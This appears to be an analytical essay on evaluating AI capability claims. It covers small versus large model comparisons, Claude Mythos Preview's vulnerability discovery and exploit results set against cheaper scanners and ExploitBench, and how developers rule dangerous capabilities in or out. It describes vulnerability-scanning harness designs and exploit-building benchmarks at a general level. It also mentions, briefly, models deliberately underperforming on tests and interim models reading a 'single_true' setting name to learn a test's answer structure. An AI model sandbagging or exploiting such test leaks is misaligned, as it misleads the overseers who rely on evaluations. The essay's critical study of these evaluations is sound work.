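These embeddings also make the model larger than its name implies. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes TRM's size as 7 million parameters plus the task embeddings. Each embedding has 512 numbers, and the ARC-AGI-1 training set included 960 puzzles with about 1,000 copies each, so the embeddings contain roughly 490 million numbers. The 7 million figure therefore leaves out most of what the system stores, although any one puzzle needs only a tiny part of the embeddings.

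Training took about three days on four H100 chips, or 288 chip-hours. That is 43 chip-minutes for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles, not counting the 1,000-copy vote. Training a large language model takes much more compute, but that training also serves many other purposes.

TRM's specialisation is narrow even among puzzles. The version that solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus scored 0% on mazes, and a different version that scored 85.3% on the mazes solved 74.7% of the Sudokus. Hidden puzzles can also be harder than public ones. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested TRM's predecessor, HRM, and measured 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with the 41% its developers had claimed on the public ones. ARC Prize had expected a small drop because it never matched the two sets for difficulty.

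The simplified model that Glass and colleagues published in November 2026 scores 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 5.4 points above TRM, and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, 0.5 points above TRM. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025.

### Testing a claim that a small model matches a large one

A claim is convincing only if both models attempt the same tasks with the same help and are scored by the same rule. If the small model has a search assistant or completion checks, the large one should too. If the small model had specialised training, the large one should be trained on the same examples. Roye-Azar and colleagues did something similar with Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters, and found that it was much slower than TRM and used far more memory. But they trained Llama only on the original puzzles, without the thousands of altered copies that TRM had learned from.

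The number of attempts also has to be equal, unless the claim is about cost. Suppose each attempt by a small model has a 15% chance of solving any task, each attempt by a large model has a 50% chance, and a perfect checker is available. With ten attempts, the small model solves a task 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the large model with one attempt. With ten attempts, the large model solves it 99.9% of the time. If the large model costs ten times as much per attempt, the first comparison is fair for a buyer with a fixed budget, but the second is a better measure of the models' abilities.

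Cost comparisons should include failed attempts, the checker and any training done specially for the test. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the winning competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task, while Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. That is about $0.83 per solved task for the winning entry and $5.85 for Opus. These figures may not include the cost of preparing the entry for the competition.

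A team at the research institute imec came close to meeting these conditions in September 2026. It ran two open models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi on the same 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Qwen3.8-27B needed one H200 chip and GLM-5.3-Flash needed four. The table shows the number of tasks solved and the cost of the chips for all 64 tasks, as Morph lists them:

| | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
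| Claude Code | 33 ($10.26) | 32 ($45.00) |
| Codex | 31 ($9.00) | 33 ($22.80) |
| Pi | 28 ($10.16) | 32 ($45.00) |

Each model solved 33 tasks in its best harness, and Qwen did so for less than half the cost. This result supports a claim of equal performance much better than a comparison across harnesses would. However, the team chose the tasks itself, and with only 64 tasks, chance could hide a real difference of 10 points or more. Morph's quoted cost of $12.90 to $26.00 per solved task is also inconsistent with the totals in its table.

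The imec tasks came from the public set, so this test leaves open whether the models would still be level on unfamiliar code. Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro, also keeps 276 tasks from private company code. On the public tasks, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%, close to the 45.9% of the larger and newer Claude Opus 4.5. On the private tasks, they scored 9.1% and 23.4%. Scale AI gave some models on its public leaderboard up to 250 turns and others only 50, so different turn limits could account for part of the discrepancy. Even so, a buyer who relied on the public scores would have thought the two models nearly equal, although Opus 4.5 solved more than twice as many of the private tasks.

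## Small models and the vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it judged the model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Within two days, the security company AISLE reported that much cheaper models, including one that runs on a single consumer graphics card, could recognise two of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found. Both reports can be accurate because AISLE tested the cheaper models on only part of the work Mythos had done.

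### What Anthropic reported

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that Mythos found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working exploits. Two of their examples became the usual test cases for other models. One is a 17-year-old fault in the FreeBSD operating system that gives a remote attacker complete control of a server. Mythos found and exploited it with no human help after the initial request. The other is a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets a remote attacker crash the machine.

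The harness was fairly simple. It put the target software in a container without internet access and ran Mythos in Claude Code, with a short prompt asking for a vulnerability. Mythos first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting fault. Separate agents then examined one file each, starting with the highest-rated. They could run the software, use a debugger and test their suspicions. They also had AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory access while a program runs. A final Mythos agent read each report and judged whether the fault was real and important.

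The OpenBSD search that found the 27-year-old fault took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the fault cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the $20,000 is the fairer figure to compare with the cost of another system's search.

Carlini and colleagues also count thousands more vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. Outsiders could check very few of them in April, since more than 99% of all the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the reviewers, so these 198 may not be typical of the rest. For some reports, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints,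 which outsiders can later use to confirm that it had the documents in April, but not that their contents were correct.

Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, turned faults it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so a success did not amount to a way to take over a user's computer. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos had no working remote exploit, although it had written several that give a local user full control.

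Anthropic sells access to its models, so impressive results help its business. The Mythos results also combine four kinds of work: choosing where to look, recognising a fault, rejecting false alarms and building a working exploit. A small model could match Mythos at one of these and fail at another.

### Recognising a fault in isolated code

AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities with AI, so it gains if customers believe that the system matters more than access to a restricted model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function on its own, explained where the function's data came from, and asked for a security assessment. The fault is a common type in which a program copies data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. All eight recognised it from a single prompt, without tools. The smallest,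 GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

The OpenBSD fault is harder to see because it depends on how the code compares numbers that wrap around after reaching a maximum. The prompt included a hint to consider this wraparound, but only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole fault. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

After publication, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran most of the models on both versions. The table gives the number of correct answers in three runs, along with Fort's grade for the single OpenBSD attempt:

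| | Faulty FreeBSD function | Repaired FreeBSD function | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 | 1 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 0 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | C |

Sensitivity is the share of real faults that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it leaves unflagged. Counting a few runs of a seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, the models flagged the faulty function in all 20 runs and passed the repaired one in only 6 of 19, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 32%. A program that always printed "vulnerable" would also have a sensitivity of 100%, so for most of these models, flagging the faulty function every time is weak evidence that they understood the fault. Fort acknowledges that the prompt probably encouraged the models to report something.

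Fort also argues that small models can be better than large ones at rejecting false alarms. His evidence is a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b judged it correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did not. GPT-OSS-120b also failed this test, yet it was the only model with a perfect record on the repaired FreeBSD code. One program isn't enough to establish a general advantage for small models, particularly since, as he notes, the program is almost certainly in large models' training data.

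Once a person had selected the function, small models matched Mythos in recognizing the FreeBSD fault. The OpenBSD result is much weaker because it consists of one complete answer from one model after a hint. Fort didn't test Mythos on the isolated code, and the small models did none of the searching that Mythos had to do.

### Finding the fault in a whole file

AISLE built a scanner called nano-analyzer to test whether cheap models could work without this help. According to Fort's *System Over Model*, the scanner handles each file separately. One call to a model produces a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. Another call looks for faults, guided by examples of common C programming errors. Each finding then goes through several rounds of review aimed at rejecting it, with a tool for searching the rest of the code. The scanner never runs the software it examines.

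Fort tested six models on the file containing the FreeBSD fault, before and after the repair, with three runs each:

| | Fault found before repair | No alarm about it after repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 2 | 3 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2 | 3 |
| gpt-5.4 | 3 | 3 |

These per-model rates come from runs on that one 1,653-line file, so they are not detection rates for a scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel. Two successes in three runs are also compatible with any true rate between about 9% and 99%.

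The right-hand column counts only alarms about the repaired fault, so a run could raise false alarms about other code in the file and still count as correct. The harness still seems to have helped, because GPT-OSS-20b wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three earlier runs but never did so in nano-analyzer.

The scanner did less well on 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It detected only a handful reliably. Fort reports detailed results for the one it detected most reliably, and gpt-5.4-nano found even that one in only one run out of three. The FreeBSD fault is therefore probably easier to detect than a typical vulnerability of this kind.

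Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, got much lower scores with a plainer prompt that asked the model to find the vulnerability. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models each made eight attempts on the whole file and eight on the faulty function alone. The table counts runs whose main finding identified all or part of the fault. Numbers in brackets also include runs that named the right function only as a secondary finding.

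| | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 (7) | 8 | 0 (0) | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 (2) | 8 | 0 (2) | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 (0) | 8 | 0 (0) | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 (0) | 3 or 4 | 0 (1) | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 (1) | 7 | 1 (8) | 8 |

Semgrep's summary reports no successes for DeepSeek on the FreeBSD function, but its run-by-run results list four and its totals list three. Its headline claim that no model found either fault without very revealing hints is too strong. GPT-5.4 twice named the right FreeBSD function and part of the mechanism when given the whole file, and most models recognised that fault when given only the function.

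The OpenBSD results do support Semgrep's complaint about hints. Semgrep divided the fault into three parts, and only 3 of the 40 function runs identified all three and also concluded that the code was faulty. Semgrep's codes for each run suggest that most runs missed the wraparound, which AISLE's prompt had told its models to consider.

Both companies tested GPT-5.4 on the whole FreeBSD file. It succeeded in 3 of 3 runs with nano-analyzer and 2 of 8 at Semgrep. Chance would produce a split this lopsided about 6% of the time, so a real difference is likely but not certain. Nano-analyzer gives the model a briefing and examples of typical faults. It also reports several findings per file, whereas Semgrep's main score counts only the top one. Counting secondary findings raises Opus 4.6 from 0 to 7 successes out of 8. Neither company tested Mythos, so the results can't show how far it leads the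 other models under the same conditions.

### False alarms across a whole kernel

Fort next ran nano-analyzer with gpt-5.4-nano over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, which took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, using coding assistants for the deeper checks. Fort reports that "a number" of those were real but doesn't give a count.

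An invented example shows why a scan like this needs so much checking. Suppose that 35 of 35,000 files contain a serious fault. A scanner has a sensitivity of 0.67 and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound files, so its specificity is 95%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 35 faulty files | 23 | 12 |
| 34,965 sound files | 1,748 | 33,217 |

Only 23 of the 1,771 flagged files are faulty, or about 1.3%. In general,

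share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, the share of all files that are faulty. It is 0.1% in this example, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. With perfect sensitivity, the scanner would find all 35 faults, but 98% of its alarms would still be false. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would help more, because about 12% of the alarms would then be real.

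Extra runs raise pass@k but don't solve this problem. If the scanner flags a file whenever any of three independent runs raises an alarm, it finds about 34 of the 35 faults, but it also flags nearly 5,000 sound files. A second review stage can help if its mistakes differ from the scanner's, but if the same model does both jobs, it may repeat its errors.

The real FreeBSD scan had a lower rate of alarms than this example, since hundreds of findings in 35,000 files are at most about 3%. Nobody knows how many real faults the scan missed, or how many were among the findings that AISLE didn't examine, so its sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated. Fort also doesn't report whether the known FreeBSD fault would have ranked among the top 30 to 40 findings. If it ranked lower, someone who read only those findings would miss it.

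*System Over Model, Tested*, a post by clearbluejar, a security researcher who sells a course on such methods, examines the false alarms more closely. He ran nano-analyzer with two open models on the part of FreeBSD that contains the known fault, about 50 files. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner marked 30 of its 157 candidates as valid. He checked all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, a deadlock unrelated to the fault Mythos found. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner marked 21 as valid, again mostly false alarms.

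Both runs missed the known fault, but for different reasons. Gemma's output described a safety check that the code doesn't contain, so the finding never reached the review stage. GPT-OSS-20b described the fault correctly in one of three review rounds, and the vote discarded it. In repeated runs, Gemma found the fault in all 17 further scans of the file, and the finding survived 11 of 14 further reviews with GPT-OSS-20b. Because nano-analyzer examines each file separately, these repeats also indicate what a larger scan would detect, but they don't reduce the number of false alarms.

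An extra stage had the same model trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could supply data, and discard findings with no such path. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4.

However, Gemma's original 30 findings didn't include the fault Mythos had found. Clearbluejar fed that fault to the new stage separately, and it passed all five runs. He tested the two abilities in separate experiments, so no single Gemma run went from 50 files to a list of five containing the known fault. He describes the survivors from the original 30 as faults that attackers can reach but that other code keeps harmless, which suggests that the stage also discarded the one real defect.

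With a suitable harness, small models can reject many false alarms, but someone still has to check what remains. Mythos had an advantage because it could run the software. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 reports that Opus 4.6 had produced with access to AddressSanitizer, and all of them were real. They credit the tool for this. A small model could use it too, although nano-analyzer doesn't.

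### Searching for new vulnerabilities

When a model is tested on old faults, the people running the test already know where the faults are. New discoveries avoid this problem. Nano-analyzer's kernel scan led to several reports to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one fault near the one Mythos had found, and the security team began investigating another, apparently 26 years old, whose severity was still undecided when Fort wrote. All of that weekend's model calls, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100, not counting the time people spent checking the results.

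These discoveries show that a very cheap model can find new faults in heavily reviewed code. Nano-analyzer examines every file, so the discoveries aren't evidence that the model can choose well where to look. If models are cheap enough, examining every file may be a good substitute for the ranking that Mythos did.

Niels Provos, who committed the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, built a harness that does choose. He describes the open-source project, IronCurtain, on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. One model coordinates the investigation, keeps a written record of it and selects which specialised agent should work next. Other agents read code, build tests and try to trigger the suspected fault.

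Provos first pointed it at his own old code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the OpenBSD fault but didn't demonstrate it. Opus 4.6 later reproduced the crash in Claude Code, with some manual steering. This replicated the finding with publicly available models, but it wasn't an independent discovery because he knew which code was faulty.

Provos's later results are better evidence of discovery. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, searched another widely used library and found an unreported 18-year-old fault. It chose what to examine and built a test that confirmed the fault. Provos then used the stronger Opus 4.7 to help assess how serious it was. However, GLM 5.1 is not a small model in practice, and it ran on its developer's servers. A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 couldn't run the workflow. A small model that can recognize an isolated fault therefore can't necessarily direct a long investigation.

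XBOW compared how well leading models discover vulnerabilities in a single harness. The company sells automated penetration tests, in which its agents attack a customer's live systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos. Its benchmark uses old versions of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. A model passes only if it demonstrates the vulnerability within 80 actions. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both could read the source code.

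Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. A few weeks earlier, XBOW (2026) had reported that Opus 4.6 missed 18% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. If the two posts use the same test, cutting the 18% miss rate by 42% puts Mythos at about 10%, level with GPT-5.5. Mythos has a clear lead when Ziegler compares the models' odds of success for a given number of output tokens. But odds make differences between high success rates look larger. A rise from 90% to 95%, for example, more than doubles the odds, from 9 to 19. For a given estimated cost, Mythos was not the best choice.

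Mythos was strongest at reading source code. When XBOW blocked access to the live site, all models did worse, but Mythos's performance dropped the least. Its judgement was less impressive. It rejected false alarms better than many earlier models, but it also discarded some real faults when the evidence didn't meet its criteria exactly. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), other vendors also got their best results when experienced researchers checked the findings.

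AISLE later looked for vulnerabilities in curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. On 24 August 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then submitted 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that curl's security team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

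This is good evidence that the searches with Mythos had missed real faults, because the maintainers made the decision and Stenberg had posted the other results first. It is much weaker evidence about small models, because Fort doesn't disclose which models AISLE's system used for curl, and in his first post on Mythos he mentions Anthropic's models among those the company had worked with. The six-to-zero score also excludes anything the other systems had found in earlier searches.

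### Building a working exploit

AISLE's tests stop before this stage. In his first test, Fort asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD fault. Several gave plausible written answers, but nobody tested whether they worked. He concedes that building exploits may require a model like Mythos, but argues that defenders need to do this less often than they need to find and fix vulnerabilities reliably.

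*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) directly tests how well models build exploits. Lee and Brumley both work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with security researchers. The benchmark contains 41 repaired vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Each model receives a description of the vulnerability and the code that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the vulnerability itself. It then has up to 300 turns to get as far as it can with the engine's normal defences switched on. An automatic grader checks for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code.

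Every model ran in the same standard harness, three times per vulnerability, and a stage counts if any of the three runs reached it. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities out of 41, with the average cost per run:

| | Triggered the fault | Some control inside the sandbox | Past the sandbox | Ran its own code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
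| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

The second column is also relevant to AISLE's recognition test. Haiku, a small model, reached the faulty code on 40 of the 41 vulnerabilities but triggered the fault on only five. Some of these faults are hard to demonstrate because they rarely cause a visible crash. Even so, explaining what is wrong with code is clearly easier than proving it on the running program.

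Changing the harness had little effect on the final stage. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one vulnerability instead of none when it used Codex, its native harness, and the average cost fell from $51 to $10. Extra prompts during the run raised GPT-5.5's count in the third column from 13 to 22 but still produced no complete exploit. Similar prompts lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's count from 16 to 8. None of these harnesses contained detailed human knowledge about exploiting V8, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a task-specific harness could add.

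Mythos cost about four times as much per run as GPT-5.5 in the standard harness, so equal spending would give GPT-5.5 about twelve attempts per vulnerability instead of three. GPT-5.5's 123 failed runs are compatible with an average success rate of up to about 2.4%. Even at that rate, twelve attempts per vulnerability would produce about 12 successes in total, probably spread over fewer than 12 vulnerabilities. Extra spending in the standard harness would therefore be unlikely to close the gap, though the far cheaper runs in Codex might allow many more attempts.

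Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's developers verified the results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives a higher figure for Mythos, 21 of 41, because it combines the ordinary runs with those that had extra prompts, which gave Mythos six attempts at each vulnerability. The 18 in the table is the figure to compare with the other models' results from three attempts.

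Because the vulnerabilities were public, Mythos could have learned about some of them in training. Carlini and colleagues noticed it referring to published exploits in a few of their own Linux tests. But Cheng and colleagues describe one ExploitBench case that memorization doesn't easily explain. Mythos carried out a plan that Lee had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about the technique.

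Another benchmark, ExploitGym, shows a large gap between Mythos and the older Opus 4.6. It has 898 known vulnerabilities, a two-hour limit and some defences switched off, and each model runs in its developer's recommended harness. Cheng and colleagues report 157 successes for Mythos and 15 for Opus 4.6. Including exploits that used a different fault from the intended one raises the totals to 226 and 36, and lowers the ratio from about 10 to about 6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement in a separate test of attacks on simulated networks.

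The lead over other frontier models didn't last. In September 2026, four months after Lee and Brumley published their results, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench.

Fort had predicted that access to real tools would probably narrow the gap in exploitation for smaller and open models. ExploitBench gave Kimi, GLM and MiniMax such tools, along with the repaired code, and none of them got past the sandbox. All three are larger than the smallest models in AISLE's tests. None of these experiments tested GPT-OSS-20b or gpt-5.4-nano on building exploits, or took any small model from an unsearched codebase to a working exploit.

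## How developers report dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a new model, the leading developers test whether it could materially help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. They compare the results of these dangerous-capability evaluations with their own thresholds and publish the outcome in a report, usually called a system card. A score such as GPT-6 Astra's on ExploitBench is only one piece of evidence. The developer also has to judge what someone could do with the model outside the test, and therefore which safeguards it needs.

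### From a feared harm to a judgement

The biology chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows the usual sequence from a feared harm to a proxy test. OpenAI fears that the model could help a novice create a known biological threat, and it calls this level of capability High. Nobody can test that directly, so OpenAI uses a proxy. It assumes that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, and gives the model four sets of questions about such problems.

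Astra's safety training makes it refuse some of these questions, and an ordinary scorer would mark a refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore publishes a second figure that counts every refusal as correct. The last column gives the bar, which comes from experts who answered the same questions:

| | Reported score | Refusals counted as correct | Expert bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
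| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On three of the tests, the bar is roughly the 80th percentile among the experts: 36 virologists for the first test, 19 scientists for the second and 12 for the fourth. On the tacit-knowledge test, the bar is the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

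Whether Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, which is below the bar, and refused or avoided 16. Counting all 16 as correct is generous, but Astra got 86% of the other 44 right, so it would probably have passed if it had answered every question.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra before release, excludes refused questions when it calculates scores. Doing the same would raise OpenAI's virology score from 55.8% to about 60%. Anyone comparing two developers' biology scores needs to know how each handled refusals.

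Three of the four results are above the threshold, and OpenAI treats Astra as High, which it describes as a precaution. It says studies in real laboratories may eventually change this conclusion. It also suspects two of the tests have become too easy to be informative about current models.

### Why ruling out a danger takes more evidence

A rule-out claim is a developer's claim that its model does not reach a stated danger threshold. Because a failed test says little about setups that nobody has tried, such a claim needs room for error:

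measured score + margin < threshold

When a developer claims that a model has not reached a capability threshold, the model's score has to fall below the threshold by a margin that covers chance, the elicitation gap and any improvement users could make before the developer tests again. Weaker elicitation requires a larger margin. A claim that a model *has* reached a threshold needs no such margin. One genuine success can establish it, and a developer can also assign the corresponding level as a precaution before it has proof.

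On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra's cyber capabilities had reached Critical, its highest level. It tightened its controls, although it had not found that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

In biology, OpenAI did make a rule-out claim. Its Critical level there means that a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. Four tests of biological prediction serve as proxies. The table gives the better score from the ordinary Astra and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trained not to refuse, wherever it reports both:

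| | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus shell used in gene therapy | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.600 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | not given | 9.40 |

Astra missed the bar on all four tests, mostly by a wide margin. The helpful-only version did little better than the ordinary one, so refusals don't explain the results. The tests are also easier in some ways than the harm they stand for. In the second test, Astra received measurements for about half of the protein's variants and had to predict the rest, which is much more constrained than designing something new. Failure is more informative as a result, because a model that can't do the easier task probably can't do the harder one.

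The first test supports the claim least. Astra's score needed to be only 14% higher to reach the bar, and a better harness raised GLM-5.1's score on SWE-bench Verified by a quarter, though a better harness may affect protein predictions quite differently. The bars are also uncertain. OpenAI calls three of them preliminary and difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

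OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound, because other prompts, further training, longer runs or a different harness might reveal more capability. To show that a model is below a capability threshold, OpenAI would also need to estimate how much higher the model could score, but it compares the measured scores directly with the threshold.

A test that OpenAI is now retiring shows that a low score can mislead. The model received five candidate proteins and had to pick those that bind to a target. Exactly one was right each time, but the model wasn't told this. Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%. A model that knew there was one right answer could score about 20% by guessing, so Astra's zero probably has more to do with the unstated number than with its knowledge of proteins. Some interim versions of the model discovered the number from the name of a software setting, which contained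 "single_true".

A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case even a careful test understates what it can do.

Google's framework includes a formal margin by setting an alert threshold below each level that would require action. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reproduces a passage stating that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the level itself. Reporting only that the model had not reached the level would have hidden that it was close.

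### The evidence that Astra is Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The most direct evidence comes from two tests that OpenAI's experts supervised. In the first, they gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and ordinary research tools, and told it to break in. Astra ran in the standard Codex harness at the highest reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could stop it for safety reasons but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the browser's normal defences.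 Astra then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In the second test, it took complete control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI doesn't state how many tokens these runs used or whether other attempts failed. That information matters little for showing that Astra *can* do this, but it would matter for estimating how often an attacker would succeed and at what price.

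The wording of the threshold is a bigger difficulty, because two targets are not obviously "many" systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, broadened the evidence by using it to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These failures don't contradict the browser result, but they suggest that Astra's success against strong defences is still inconsistent and that OpenAI's label is partly precautionary.

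OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) charts exploit-building results for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which OpenAI gives to approved defenders. The chart does not cover the version ordinary customers use, which would refuse much of the work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that developers should always publish results both with safeguards, to describe the product, and without them, to show what a thief or successful jailbreaker would get.

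### Anthropic's rule-out claims

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

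Three weeks after ruling out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5. According to the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026), the two models differed only modestly across the tests, and several weaknesses behind the Mythos 5.1 verdict had not improved.

Anthropic often argues by comparison with another model. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not reach its threshold for automated AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mainly concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond a more capable one. The approach is efficient, and it cancels some errors if both models ran under the same conditions. But these comparisons all depend on the assessment of the strongest model, so if testers missed an ability there, every later comparison repeats the mistake. The approach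 also stops working when the new model overtakes the old one, and Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1 in AI research.

The argument from weaknesses is better in one respect. A total score can rise without anyone knowing which skill improved, but a persistent weakness shows which skill an expert would still have to supply. A harness might be able to supply that skill instead. Completion checks kept a 2-billion-parameter model from stopping too early, and a second model or a human reviewer might similarly catch poor scientific judgement.

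Anthropic's newest assessment, for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, relied on an exercise in which teams of experts used the model to work on two research scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders scored every team's plan 3 out of 10 or lower for feasibility. They estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.

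The blogger thezvi quotes these results from the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what number would have triggered the threshold. The complaint is fair, because time saved almost doubled from one model to the next while the verdict stayed the same. The verdict must therefore depend mainly on feasibility or on the quality of judgement, and readers can't tell how much either would have to improve to change it. The time figures are also estimates by people who had just seen the work, and a group working without the model would provide a more reliable comparison.

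The same exercise ran into operational problems with Anthropic's products and with tool use. If the exercise is used to rule out a capability, these problems are a flaw in the elicitation, because a determined group could fix them. The margin should therefore allow for what the teams would have achieved without these problems.

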